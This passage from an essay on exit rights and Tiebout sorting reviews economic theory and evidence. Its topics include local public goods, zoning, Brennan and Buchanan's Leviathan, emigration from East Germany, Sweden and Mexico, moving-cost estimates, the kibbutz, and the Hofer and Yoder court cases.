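The explanation draws on simulated annealing, a computer method for finding good solutions to complicated problems. The computer starts by making many random changes, including some that make matters worse, so that it doesn't settle for the first tolerable answer, and later makes fewer. A divided community with unstable politics behaves similarly. Its policy keeps changing, so some people leave and others arrive. As like-minded people gather, they disagree less and the policy settles down. In Barton, a chance swing to policy B would have started the sorting without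 three people having to move together.

Seagren (2015), in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model*, reproduced the simulation and varied the voters' preferences. The results for a single jurisdiction held up well, but those for several jurisdictions were more sensitive to these preferences, so the finding about communities that people can leave is less secure. Even if it holds, people who cannot move would live through the unstable years without being able to choose a better place.

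### What the theorists proved

Economists who tried to turn Tiebout's argument into mathematics asked whether people would reach an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to move again, and whether the outcome would be efficient. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change could benefit someone without harming someone else.

Ashby and Barton were in an inefficient equilibrium at the start. Nobody could gain by moving alone, although the sorted arrangement would have been better for 98 people and no worse for the other 102 if moving was free. In other cases there may be no equilibrium. Suppose rich people want to live apart from the poor, while poor people want to live where taxes on the rich pay for good services. Whenever the rich start a new town, the poor have a reason to follow, and the rich then have a reason to leave again.

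Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, constructed a rigorous version of Tiebout's theory in which equilibria exist and are Pareto optimal. He also gave counterexamples showing that, in more general versions, equilibria may not exist or may be inefficient. The rigorous version avoids these failures through very special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". For instance, if a town with twice as many people needs twice as many teachers and police officers, residents save nothing by sharing them. Buying services from a town is then much like buying shoes from a shop, so a market works. The flood wall was a problem because protecting a hundred households with it costs no more than protecting one. Bewley concluded that Tiebout's idea does not lead to a satisfactory general theory of local public goods.

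Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, likewise held that choice among communities is efficient only under "very special and unreasonable assumptions". Otherwise, there may be the wrong number of communities, the wrong people in each, or the wrong services. In a population where some people like public goods and others do not, he found that the best arrangement depended on whether the government could tell the two groups apart, charge them differently, and stop them from leaving.

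An example with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. A library costs 20,000 a year, however many people use it. A hundred keen readers value it at 300 each, and a hundred other residents value it at 60 each. If the town charges everyone 100, the others would rather found a town without a library, which leaves the readers to pay 200 each. All 200 people would be better off in one town that charged readers 150 and everyone else 50. But the town would have to know who the readers were, and readers would have a reason to hide their interest in books to avoid the higher charge, which is the same problem Tiebout set out to solve.

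If the library can check who uses it, it could sell a full ticket for 150 and a restricted one for 50. People with restricted tickets would be unable to borrow some books, even though lending them would cost nothing extra, but Stiglitz showed that such charges can still be better than splitting the community in two. So even when a split looks like successful sorting, everyone in the original community may have been better off staying together.

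Stiglitz thought Tiebout's insight into the importance of choice was extremely valuable for policy, and he warned that formal analysis might vastly underestimate the virtues of providing public goods locally.

### Moving away from pollution

Sorting could be useful without being perfectly efficient, but only if people move because of what places offer. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tested this with air pollution in urban California between 1990 and 2000. They covered the urban areas with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, rather than use census districts, which officials redraw and try to fill with similar people. For each circle, they estimated population and income in both years, and toxic emissions from nearby plants that had to report them to the federal government. These reports had become public in 1989, so residents had new information to act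 on.

They then compared population changes in circles with different exposure. Changes in the local economy could lead plants to open or close and also make people move, so they limited some comparisons to circles in the same school district or postal area, where jobs and schools would be much alike. Circles already exposed to emissions in 1990 lost 10 to 16 per cent of their population relative to unexposed circles. Newly exposed circles lost 5 to 9 per cent, and circles whose exposure ended gained 5 to 7 per cent.

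These figures give a nearly empty circle as much weight as a crowded one. When Banzhaf and Walsh gave more weight to circles with more people, the loss in places that were already polluted fell to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the gain where exposure ended fell to between 2 and 3 per cent. With this weighting, most of their estimates for newly exposed circles could have been due to chance. Only about 1 per cent of the circles had become newly exposed, so these estimates rested on little data.

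Earlier studies had mixed results. One found that people moved into Californian counties where the air was improving, but studies of hazardous waste sites found little change in who lived nearby. Banzhaf and Walsh suspected that short moves within large census districts had gone undetected. Baicker, Clemens and Singhal also describe the evidence for the main predictions of Tiebout's model as mixed.

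The Californian results are good evidence that some people respond to local conditions. But Banzhaf and Walsh expected most such moves to stay within a metropolitan area, because people have jobs and families there. Someone who moves a mile to escape a chemical plant can keep the same job and friends, but may lose both by moving to a self-governing community with different laws. The results are therefore little evidence of how many people would move between such communities.

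Nearly everybody prefers clean air, so these people were not sorting by taste either, unlike those in Ashby and Barton. In Banzhaf and Walsh's theoretical model, richer households outbid poorer ones for homes in cleaner places, and the data were consistent with this. Average household income grew by about $2,000 to $3,000 less in circles that were already polluted than in comparable circles, although this result was weaker when circles were weighted by population. Moving reveals what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have, so the people who stayed had not shown that they liked pollution.

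School spending is closer to Tiebout's original subject, and economists still study it with models in which people choose where to live. Feng and Ruggieri (2025) first compare American school districts where voters narrowly approved higher spending with districts where voters narrowly rejected it. This shows the effects of the spending where opinion is evenly divided, much as it was in Ashby and Barton. Feng and Ruggieri then use a model of local jurisdictions that compete for residents to estimate the effects where the vote was not close.

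### Free riders and the right to exclude

High house prices can keep poorer families out of a town without anyone intending it. Towns can also keep them out deliberately, and under Tiebout's theory, they have a reason to.

American towns have traditionally paid for schools and police through property taxes. Suppose every house in a town is worth 500,000, the tax is 2 per cent, and services cost 10,000 per household, so the tax exactly covers the cost. A family that builds a house worth 100,000 pays only 2,000 for the same services, and the neighbours must cover the other 8,000. If many families do this, the original residents may leave for a new town, and people looking for cheap services have a reason to follow them.

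Hamilton (1975), in *Zoning and Property Taxation in a System of Local Governments*, argued that zoning could prevent this. As *The Property Tax as a Capital Tax* explains, he assumed that enough towns existed to offer every combination of housing and services people wanted, that houses in the same town had the same value, and that each town enforced a minimum house value. That minimum would stop the family with 100,000 to spend from building in the expensive town. Everyone in a town would pay the same tax for the same services, so the tax would work like a price.

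The economist Stephen Coate agrees that zoning can produce an efficient result in principle, but argues that communities are unlikely to choose the right rules and that people may be worse off in the long run than they would be without zoning. Only a town's existing residents vote on its rules, not the people those rules keep out.

Exclusion was part of Tiebout's theory from the start. A town that had reached its optimal size was supposed to stay there, and he thought zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors" would be enough to keep it at that size. He also observed in a footnote that people want to associate with "nice" people. In American suburbs of the time, agreements of this kind often kept out Black families who could afford to live there. A town can exclude people to protect its school budget or to enforce a prejudice, and nothing in the theory prevents it from doing the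 latter.

Efficient sorting therefore tends to need a right to exclude newcomers, or at least to charge them what they will cost. Alexander's extra tax on opportunists deals with free riders only after they have left. Charging in advance would be simpler, but it would still keep out people who couldn't pay. Any system in which everyone pays for what they receive also leaves little for those who need more than they can afford. According to Fischel, the economist George Stigler pointed out in 1957 that mobile taxpayers undermine a local government's ability to redistribute wealth. If communities therefore can't support the poor, the job falls to the top layer, which then needs a much larger budget.

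Exclusion can also protect a community's way of life. Three newcomers were enough to change Barton's policy, and the supporters of A might have kept A by refusing to admit them. A small religious community that had to accept everyone could lose control of its laws in the same way. But turning the three away would also have prevented the sorting that gave 98 people the policy they wanted.

Communities that are allowed to exclude people will exclude some more than others. A healthy engineer will probably have several offers. A person whose medical care costs far more than she can pay may have the same right to leave, but every community that watches its budget has a reason to refuse her. She could still go to Alexander's capital, where the communities that had refused her would help pay for her care through their taxes to UniGov.

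## When the threat of leaving restrains a ruler

In Tiebout's model, towns offer fixed packages of taxes and services, and the people who run them aren't trying to enrich themselves. Other rulers may want to collect as much as possible and provide as little as possible in return. Supporters of exit expect even these rulers to behave better if residents can leave, because residents who leave stop paying them.

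In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Brennan and Buchanan worked out this argument for a government that cares only about revenue, which they called Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. It raises revenue R, spends G on public goods and keeps the surplus, S = R − G. If the constitution makes it spend a fixed share *a* of its revenue on public goods, it keeps (1 − *a*)R, so it still gains by taxing more. Few governments care only about revenue, but anyone designing a constitution has reason to prepare for a bad one.

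Brennan and Buchanan considered an extreme case in which moving is free, people care only about their economic returns, and no place has an advantage over the others. A government there that takes more than the cost of the services people want loses everyone to its competitors, so its surplus is zero however greedy it is. Nozick found a similar result in his imagined worlds, where leaving is also free.

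People who love the coast, or earn more there, will put up with a higher tax before they leave, so the government there can take more from them. Brennan and Buchanan therefore concluded that the most attractive places are the most open to exploitation, while "pedestrian" ones, with neither sunny beaches nor oil, may escape it. Moving costs also let a government take more. Since these costs tend to rise with distance, Brennan and Buchanan saw an advantage in having many small governments close together.

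Governments would also find it harder to agree not to compete if there were many of them. Brennan and Buchanan expected governments to press for a uniform tax that the centre would collect and share out, with penalties for any member that undercut the rest. They noted that in federations almost all transfers between governments pass through the centre, as their theory predicts. But the centre may also handle transfers because it can collect taxes more cheaply. Even so, a top layer that evens out taxes, as Alexander's UniGov does, could end up protecting rulers from competition.

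Because nobody can escape the central government's taxes by moving, Brennan and Buchanan wanted the constitution to limit that government to a narrow tax base, enough to keep the peace and protect rights. They would still have put some limits on local taxes, but expected mobility to provide more of the restraint there.

### A ruler and a thousand residents

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 residents, all of whom could get the same services elsewhere without paying any take. Their exit costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each resident leaves if the take exceeds her exit cost. The ruler must set the same take, *t*, for everyone.

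At a take of *t*, 100*t* people leave and the ruler collects *t* × (1,000 − 100*t*). His best choice is 5, at which 500 people stay and he collects 2,500. He would collect only 2,400 at a take of 4, with 600 people staying, or at a take of 6, with 400 staying. If nobody could leave, he could take 10 from each resident and collect 10,000. The threat of leaving therefore restrains him, although the 500 people who leave bear total exit costs of about 1,250.

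If all exit costs are halved, the best take falls to 2.5. Again 500 people stay, and the ruler collects 1,250. The residents who never move also benefit, because they pay half as much. But the ruler has an incentive to raise exit costs. Doubling the original costs would raise his best take to 10 and his revenue to 5,000, so he would pay up to 2,500 to do it. The top layer could stop him from building a wall, but he might instead withhold pensions from people who leave or teach residents that life elsewhere is dangerous.

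The effect also depends on whose exit costs fall. Suppose the top layer makes leaving free for the 500 residents whose original costs were below 5, and does nothing for the others. The ruler's best take is still 5, and what keeps it from rising is that some residents who would tolerate 5 would leave at 6. The people who were going to leave anyway can now do so more easily, but those who stay gain nothing.

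Now suppose the ruler can see each person's original exit cost and takes exactly that amount, and that people stay when they would lose the same amount either way. He takes 1 from the resident who would lose 1 by leaving, and 9 from the resident who would lose 9. Nobody leaves, and he collects 5,000. Under the single take, the second resident paid only 5, because the ruler could not take more from her without taking more from everyone and driving some of them away. Other people's ability to leave protected her only while the ruler had to take the same amount from everyone. Her own right to leave still limits her loss to 9.

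A real ruler cannot see how much each resident would lose by leaving, but he can make good guesses. A homeowner who has children at school and speaks only the local language probably has more to lose than a young single tenant. A tax on houses falls more heavily on the homeowner, and the ruler can offer tax breaks to firms that might move away. A right to exit does not forbid either policy. To preserve the protection that mobile residents give to others, the top layer would also have to examine each community's taxes and decide which differences were legitimate.

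The threat of leaving has little force against a ruler who does not need his residents. Suppose the ruler who takes 5 from each of 500 people also receives 10,000 from an oilfield worked by foreigners. If all the residents left, he would lose only a fifth of his income. If getting rid of a critic is worth more than 5 to him, he gains by driving her out. The blogger srconstantin contrasts small groups, where one departure can be dangerous, with empires, where leaving is a great loss to the emigrant and does the empire no harm. Losing millions of taxpayers would harm an empire unless it could replace them.

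### The search for Leviathan

Brennan and Buchanan predicted from their theory that, other things being equal, government would be smaller where taxing and spending are more decentralised, where the separate units are smaller and more alike, and where fewer people have special reasons to stay in one place. Economists call this testable prediction the Leviathan hypothesis. As casual evidence, Brennan and Buchanan observed that local governments do not set property taxes at the level that would raise the most revenue. Mobility could explain this, but so could the fact that property owners vote.

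In *Searching for Leviathan*, Oates (1985) tested whether the public sector is smaller where public finances are more decentralised. He found no robust or significant relationship. Economists have since run many more tests, both across countries and across regions or localities within one country, but have not reached a consensus.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as decentralised. A town that spends a central government grant may look independent in the public accounts, but it does not have to compete for taxpayers to get that money. Brennan and Buchanan expected competition to restrain local governments only if they raised their own revenue. Decentralisation can also make government larger. Oates discussed the economic historian John Wallis's suggestion that citizens may be willing to entrust more to government when it is decentralised. Small units may also have higher costs,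 because they spread the cost of a hospital or a tax office over fewer people.

Even a clear finding that fragmented government is smaller would not show that rulers take less. Suppose a town raises 100 in taxes. It spends 80 on services that residents value, and its officials keep the other 20. Competition then reduces its revenue to 90. If the town still spends 80 on services, the officials keep only 10. But if they still keep 20, spending on services falls to 70 and the residents may be worse off. Competition can also shrink well-meaning governments, because each may provide less than its residents want for fear that a higher tax will drive some of them away.

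Brennan and Buchanan acknowledged an extreme version of this problem. Suppose moving is free and a public good, such as protection from asteroids, benefits every community equally, whoever pays for it. Any community that taxes its residents to provide the good will lose them to communities that do not. Competition then prevents exploitation but also leaves the good unprovided. Brennan and Buchanan thought this might still be better than giving the task to a central Leviathan, depending on how much the centre would waste. In data on the size of government, the missing protection would appear as lower spending, which would look like a success for competition.

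### Critics who leave and critics who stay

The residents in the model can only pay or leave, but real residents can also organise. Suppose that a petition with 600 signatures would force the ruler to give up the take altogether. If none of the 1,000 residents could leave, there would be more than enough people to sign it. If they can leave and the ruler takes 5, only 500 remain, which is too few. A take of 3 would be riskier for him, because 700 would stay and could force him to give it up. The option to leave helps those who use it, but those who stay may then be too few to resist the ruler.

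The loss is greater if the first people to leave are the best organisers, as with the parents in Hirschman's school. A government can encourage such departures. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Cuba has occasionally relaxed its limits on emigration to relieve political pressure, most notably during the Mariel boatlift of 1980, and this has arguably strengthened the regime.

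But some emigrants still influence politics at home. The Cato Institute also says that Mexicans in the United States helped end the long rule of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party. And people who could leave may be more willing to speak out, because they have somewhere to go if the authorities punish them.

The political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people can also gain power from being unable to leave easily, because it gives them a reason to act together. He is responding to theorists who concluded that power comes only from easy exit. He thinks people are in the worst position when leaving is too hard for the threat to be effective but still easy enough to draw away some of the critics. The 500 residents who could not complete their petition were in roughly this position.

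### East Germany

For much of its history, East Germany weakened opposition at home by letting opponents leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* analysed more than 500 randomly selected applications to leave the country and found that officials were significantly more likely to let applicants go if they had engaged in active opposition. The files averaged about 40 pages per case, which allowed the government to pick out the people it wanted to be rid of and keep others in. Like the ruler who knows how hard it would be for each person to leave, the officials had detailed information about individuals, but they used it to choose who left.

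In 1989 the East German government lost control over who left. Large numbers of people fled to West Germany while demonstrations grew in the major cities, and the flight and protests together brought down the regime. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, examined these events because they did not fit his earlier emphasis on exit and voice as alternatives. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig who had seen the protests there up close, had already pointed out this mismatch. Hirschman used documents and newspapers, and talked to participants in Leipzig and Dresden in 1992.

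Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted "we want out" and others "we're staying here". A Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that the two groups were marching separately. Activists later told Hirschman that "we're staying here" could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The slogan was a threat to a government that had been letting its opponents go.

A likely explanation for the combination is that people who saw thousands leaving realised how many others were discontented and how little the government could do about it. The sociologist Steven Pfaff studied the same revolution, particularly in Leipzig and the surrounding region of Saxony, in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). He argued that mass departures can encourage protest, but only up to a certain level.

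East Germany was also an unusual case. West Germany was larger, richer and more democratic, and it treated East Germans as its own citizens, so it would admit those who got out. The East German state could hardly survive if its people were free to move there. The Soviet Union's decision not to send in troops mattered too, and researchers studying one revolution cannot separate the effect of that decision from the effect of the departures.

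### Swedish emigration and the labour movement

There is more data on Sweden, where the process was slower. About 1.3 million Swedes, equal to a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2019) examines how this emigration affected politics in the places the emigrants left.

Karadja and Prawitz looked for differences in emigration that had nothing to do with local politics, because a simple comparison of places with high and low emigration could mislead. In some places, oppressive employers may have driven people to leave and also suppressed unions. In others, better wages or information may have helped people both to emigrate and to organise.

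Unusual frosts in the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867 ruined harvests and gave people a reason to leave. Leaving was easier near Gothenburg and Malmö, the ports that handled more than 95 per cent of emigrants. Frost could also have affected politics by making people poor, and a nearby port could have done so through trade. Karadja and Prawitz allowed for each of these effects and used only the extra emigration from places with both frost and a nearby port. Once a place had sent emigrants, more tended to follow, and up to half of them travelled on prepaid tickets, often sent by relatives in America. The early frosts could therefore influence emigration for decades.

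They applied this method to about 2,400 municipalities and 1.1 million recorded emigrants. In a working-paper version of the study, they estimated that doubling a municipality's emigration raised average membership of the labour movement between 1900 and 1920 by 2.3 percentage points. That would move a municipality from the average to the 90th percentile. A 10 per cent increase in emigration raised participation in the 1909 general strike by about 0.3 percentage points and the left's vote share in elections between 1911 and 1921 by 1.2 points.

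Emigration also appeared to affect what local governments did. Doubling it raised welfare spending in 1919 by about 1.1 kronor per person, or 40 per cent of the average. Places with more emigration already spent more in 1918, when richer residents could have up to 40 times as many votes as others. Local elites may have been making concessions to people who could leave, although Karadja and Prawitz did not rule out other explanations.

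The chance of emigrating probably strengthened Swedish workers' bargaining position. Employers could dismiss, evict and blacklist union members, but a worker with relatives in America had less to fear. In Stockholm, unions ran English courses and helped colleagues to emigrate. In the town of Ljusne, the main employer owned all the buildings and prohibited union organising. After a clash with the local Social Democratic club in 1906, he dismissed its leaders, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated, and the national press coverage badly damaged his reputation. It is less clear how much this helped the people who stayed. The plant closed the following year, although the company said it would pay pensions to its older workers.

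Emigration could also have encouraged unions by raising wages and speeding up industrial growth. But the results for union membership and strikes still held when Karadja and Prawitz measured them per industrial worker. They also found little sign that emigrants had spread American ideas, since free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American influences, did not gain members in places with more emigration.

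The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes the findings. In 2020, he argued that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data, and that the combination of frost and a nearby port was probably related to other influences on politics. His revised comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), added that the study had not accounted for migration within Sweden, and questioned its statistical inference. He found that correcting any one of several problems left no relationship between emigration and political outcomes.

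In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, Karadja and Prawitz (2020) answered the first version of the criticism with two tests that indicated no bias from the missing emigrants. They also said that Pettersson-Lidbom's controls removed much of the variation needed to detect an effect, and that their results held when they controlled for frost and region in other ways. The frost measurements came from only 32 weather stations, so many municipalities shared readings and provided less independent evidence than their number suggests. At Ljusne, some workers used emigration to resist an employer, but researchers still dispute whether emigration strengthened the labour movement across Sweden.

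### Mexico before and after 1929

Evidence from Mexico points the other way. The political scientist Emily Sellars (2016) studied the redistribution of land from large estates to villagers, which began while many Mexicans were emigrating to the United States. The American stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression largely closed off this route. Sellars compared areas of high and low emigration before and after the crash, using a method that allowed for lasting differences between them. Land reform in high-emigration areas lagged behind reform in low-emigration areas before 1929, but outpaced it after 1930.

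The timing makes this persuasive because events in New York, not decisions in Mexican villages, changed the opportunity to leave. But the Depression could also have affected these areas in other ways, such as by cutting off money from relatives abroad or sending emigrants home. Sellars later extended the argument to Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and El Salvador from the 1960s to the 1980s. According to her summary on a University of Oxford page, collective action and land redistribution increased when individual migration became harder and decreased when it became easier.

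If the Swedish and Mexican results are both right, they may differ partly because of who needed the people who could leave. Swedish employers and landowners worried about losing workers, and unions could use that worry in bargaining. Mexican villagers wanted land, and a man who could earn wages in the United States had less reason to join a long and possibly dangerous campaign for a plot at home. Landowners may even have been relieved to see him go. Emigration from Italy before the First World War also seems to have reduced opposition.

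Another difference is that Karadja and Prawitz compared places by how many people had left over several decades, while Sellars looked at what happened when leaving became easier or harder. A district that many people have left might be quiet while others can still follow them, and become militant when they no longer can. The Swedish estimates are compatible with this. Emigration had no clear effect on labour movement membership in 1890 or 1895, but the effect was clear from 1900 and kept growing when the First World War reduced emigration. Karadja and Prawitz suggested that unions depended less on the threat to emigrate once they were established. Another possibility is that people who would otherwise have left stayed and joined the movement instead.

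An enforceable right to exit is meant to prevent closures like the one that came before the reversal in Mexico. If Sellars is right, such a right may make it harder for reformers within a community to keep their allies, unless the community's rulers have as much reason to fear departures as Swedish employers did.

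## What leaving costs and who cannot afford it

A global authority can stop a community from holding people by force, but leaving may still be too hard for them. For example, a woman of thirty-five who wants to leave the religious farming colony she grew up in needs money for the journey, a deposit on a flat and food until her first wages arrive. The colony owns everything in common, so she cannot take her share of its land and machinery, which may be worth far more than she needs. She has run a kitchen for eighty people but has no certificate to show an employer. Her parents and sisters may refuse to see her again, and she may speak the language of the surrounding country badly. If she believes that God punishes those who leave, that fear makes leaving harder. She may also know too little about life elsewhere to judge whether it would suit her, and the places she would choose may not admit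 her.

Some of the burdens of leaving are easier to reduce than others, since a loan can pay for a flat but can't make up for leaving a sister behind. Lacking ready money is also a separate problem from facing a high cost. The woman might gladly repay 5,000 from her later wages and still be unable to go, because nobody will lend to someone who owns nothing.

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry divided these costs into three kinds to decide which ones a state should try to reduce. Some are intrinsic, such as losing the colony's worship, which only members can share. Others arise because former friends choose to avoid the person who left, as they are entitled to do. Barry thought the state should act against the third kind, external costs, which the group has no right to impose, as when an employer dismisses someone for changing religion. People disagree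 about which losses count as external, and common property is one of the hardest cases.

### Inferring a cost from people who stay

*The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (Kennan and Walker, 2011) estimates the cost of moving between American states, using data on white men with a high-school education from a long-running survey. In the model, a man compares the income he could expect in many places and can move repeatedly, including back to where he started. Expected income substantially influenced moves between states, but the average mover also faced an estimated cost of about $312,000 in 2010 dollars, not counting random changes in his circumstances.

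This figure is far higher than what removal firms charge. Kennan and Walker inferred it from how rarely people move when they could earn more elsewhere. Their model also includes "payoff shocks", random gains and losses that stand for everything the survey does not record, such as a divorce or a job offer from a cousin. Every place has new shocks in every period, so people would keep moving if moving were free. Since most people stay put, the model matches their behaviour only if the cost of moving is very large.

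The men who did move faced much lower costs, because they chose when to go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move costs 300,000 and would bring 60,000 in extra income, so in an ordinary year a man stays. Then one year his marriage ends and a friend offers him work in another state. Together these events make the move worth another 280,000 to him, so he goes and is 40,000 better off. If the events are counted as part of the cost, his move cost only 20,000. *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models* (Howard, 2024) reports that the average cost estimated this way is negative. The larger figure is closer to what it would take to compensate someone for moving at a time he had not chosen.

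Howard also shows that the larger figure depends on choices that have nothing to do with the people who move. In the simplest case, there are two equally attractive places and a share *m* of the people in each moves to the other in every period. The inferred cost is then

(1/µ) × ln((1 − *m*)/*m*),

where µ measures how strongly people respond to differences in wages. If 2 per cent move each year, the cost is about 3.9/µ. An economist who divides the same year into months will find that about 0.17 per cent move each month, and will infer a cost of about 6.4/µ. Nobody has behaved differently, but the monthly model gives people twelve times as many shocks to ignore.

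The estimated average cost of moving also depends on how an economist divides the map. Howard imagines one economist who treats every American house as a separate place, and another who divides the country into odd-numbered and even-numbered houses. The first would infer an average cost more than five times as high as the second. Accounting for people's birthplaces lowers the estimate, because birthplace helps predict where they will go. Howard concludes that these averages measure how well a model predicts people's next location. The $312,000 figure is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone would suffer by moving.

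### Asking people what a move would cost them

Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, avoided some of these problems by asking people directly, in a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Respondents read descriptions of places that differed in income, housing costs, crime, distance from family and a few other respects, and were told to assume everything else was the same. They then gave the probability that they would choose each place or stay at home. Because the researchers decided how the places differed, they could separate a dislike of moving from a dislike of the destination.

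The average cost of moving, excluding the van and other expenses, was $54,000, roughly a year's income. The median was $31,000. Nearly a quarter of people had costs above $100,000, while a fifth had costs of zero or less, which means they would have welcomed a move for its own sake. Costs averaged $23,000 for respondents who called themselves "mobile" and $155,000 for those who called themselves "rooted". The median person would have given up over 43 per cent of their income to live near family and friends.

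The survey questions were hypothetical, but people who later moved had given answers that implied much lower costs. The averages also leave out about 12 per cent of the sample, whose costs Koşar and colleagues treated as infinite because they said they would certainly stay in every case. The survey covered moves within one country, where people keep their citizenship and usually their language, so leaving for a community with different laws would probably cost more.

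Poor people may stay because they cannot afford to leave, but they may also have other reasons. Koşar and colleagues note that high estimates of moving costs could partly reflect a lack of savings or an inability to borrow. Notowidigdo, in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, found that American towns gain more people when demand for labour rises than they lose when it falls, and that the difference is larger among low-skill workers. He attributed these workers' comparative immobility to falling housing costs and social transfers, which reduce the losses of those who stay, rather than to higher moving costs. The poorest residents of a self-governing community may therefore stay through bad times only because rents are low, even if they could afford to leave.

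### How many people move

Moving has become less common in the United States. Koşar and colleagues report that 19.6 per cent of residents moved within the country in 1985 and 9.8 per cent in 2018. A larger Census Bureau survey gives somewhat higher figures for recent years but also shows a decline, from 13.7 per cent in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2024, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Americans faced higher housing costs as fewer moved or married in 2024*. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) reports that 19 per cent of movers changed states in 2024. Together, these figures imply that about 2 per cent of Americans moved to another state that year.

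More people move over a longer period. *Geographic Immobility in the United States* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, used tax and social security records to follow people who were aged between 15 and 50 in 2001. By 2016, a quarter had changed states at least once. The share who stayed in the same state was at least 62 per cent at every age, and varied more with income than with sex, race or country of birth. At the age of 26, about 80 per cent of Americans live within 100 miles of where they grew up, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Who Moves Where and Why*.

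Citizens of the European Union have a legal right to live and work in any member country, but few use it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted about 14 million of them living in another member country at the start of 2024, roughly 3 per cent of the EU's population. About 1.5 million people, or about 0.3 per cent, moved from one member country to another in 2023, around a sixth of the rate at which Americans move between states. The need to learn a language and get qualifications recognised probably accounts for much of the difference. A lack of incentive is an unlikely explanation, because wages differ more between Bulgaria and Germany than between most American states.

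### What members left behind on the kibbutz

Communities can also keep their members by making it expensive to leave. The Israeli kibbutz, a voluntary community whose members traditionally shared all income equally, is the best-studied example. The first opened in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. Members brought all their property with them and lost their share of the common property if they left.

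*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) explains why a community that shares income equally might need such a rule. People join when they are young and do not yet know how much they could earn. Equal sharing insures them against illness, bad luck and low ability. But once they discover their abilities, those who could earn most outside have a reason to leave, and the insurance depends on their income.

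Common property can keep high earners in a kibbutz, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half the members could earn 100 outside and half could earn 60, and each would produce the same amount inside. Each has also contributed property worth 30. Sharing everything equally gives each member 110, so even the high earners stay. If the property is worth only 10 per member, an equal share is 90, and the high earners leave for 100. The low earners then share all the property and receive 80 each. The kibbutz could keep the high earners by paying them 100 and the others 80, but that would end equal sharing.

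A financial crisis let Abramitzky test this reasoning. Before the crisis, the kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts and had similar living standards. They had borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge homes so that children could live with their parents. In 1985, the government's anti-inflation programme suddenly made many of their loans much more expensive. How badly each kibbutz suffered depended largely on when it had borrowed, and a later regulation ended the mutual guarantee. Kibbutzim that had been about equally rich now differed widely in wealth.

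Abramitzky assembled data on 184 kibbutzim and combined these with census records from 1983 and 1995. Over 20 per cent of members left between those years, and the leavers had more education and skill than those who stayed. Fewer members left the richer kibbutzim, which were also more likely to keep equal sharing. An increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised the probability of keeping it from about 14 to 26 per cent. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology also kept equal sharing more often, but ideology explained less of the variation than wealth did and had no important effect on how many people left.

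Abramitzky acknowledges that losses in the crisis depended partly on the decisions of financial officers, not only on luck, and a well-run kibbutz might have kept both its money and its members. His measures of ideology, such as votes for socialist parties, could miss much of what members believed. The Bank of Israel published a review of his book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* that also advises care in applying the evidence from 1983 to 1995 to a longer period.

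*Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky 2004) linked individuals across the two censuses and found, as comparisons between kibbutzim do, that the most able were the most likely to leave. It also found that people who joined had poorer prospects than comparable people who did not. Kibbutzim had good reason to be selective, and Stanford Magazine reports that they put applicants through long trial periods.

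Abramitzky told the magazine that on leaving, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". The house and the swimming pool made life on a kibbutz better, which also made leaving more expensive. A high exit cost can therefore be a sign that a community treats its members well. In the earlier model of a ruler who extracts as much as he can, a high exit cost only let him take more. On a kibbutz, low earners benefited, and many of the high earners had agreed to the arrangement when they might still have become low earners.

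### Hutterite property and Amish schooling

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a stricter version of the same rule. The Hutterites are a Christian group who live in farming colonies and hold all goods in common as a religious duty. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked the court to dissolve the colony and give them a share of its assets, which their work had helped to build.

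The former members lost their case because the articles they had signed gave all property to the colony and nothing to anyone who left the faith, and the majority of the judges held them to that agreement. Justice Pigeon dissented. He argued that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church cannot make rules that in practice take this freedom away. A man with no savings, little schooling and a family to feed could hardly change his religion under such rules.

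The majority's reasoning depends on the agreement being a real choice. Hutterites are baptised into the church as adults, so they do consent in a way that a child cannot. But someone who grew up in a colony makes that choice without ever having owned anything, and refusing baptism would also mean leaving home with nothing. The argument for the colony is that paying members who leave would be unfair to those who remain. If each departing member could claim a share, the colony might have to sell land, and members who still believed in common ownership would lose the means to practise it.

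Much earlier in life, schooling affects how hard it will be to leave. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. The Amish, who live apart from much of modern society, accept basic schooling but object to high school. They think it teaches competition and worldly success at an age when young people should be learning Amish work and habits. The state fined three fathers for keeping children of fourteen and fifteen at home. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers.

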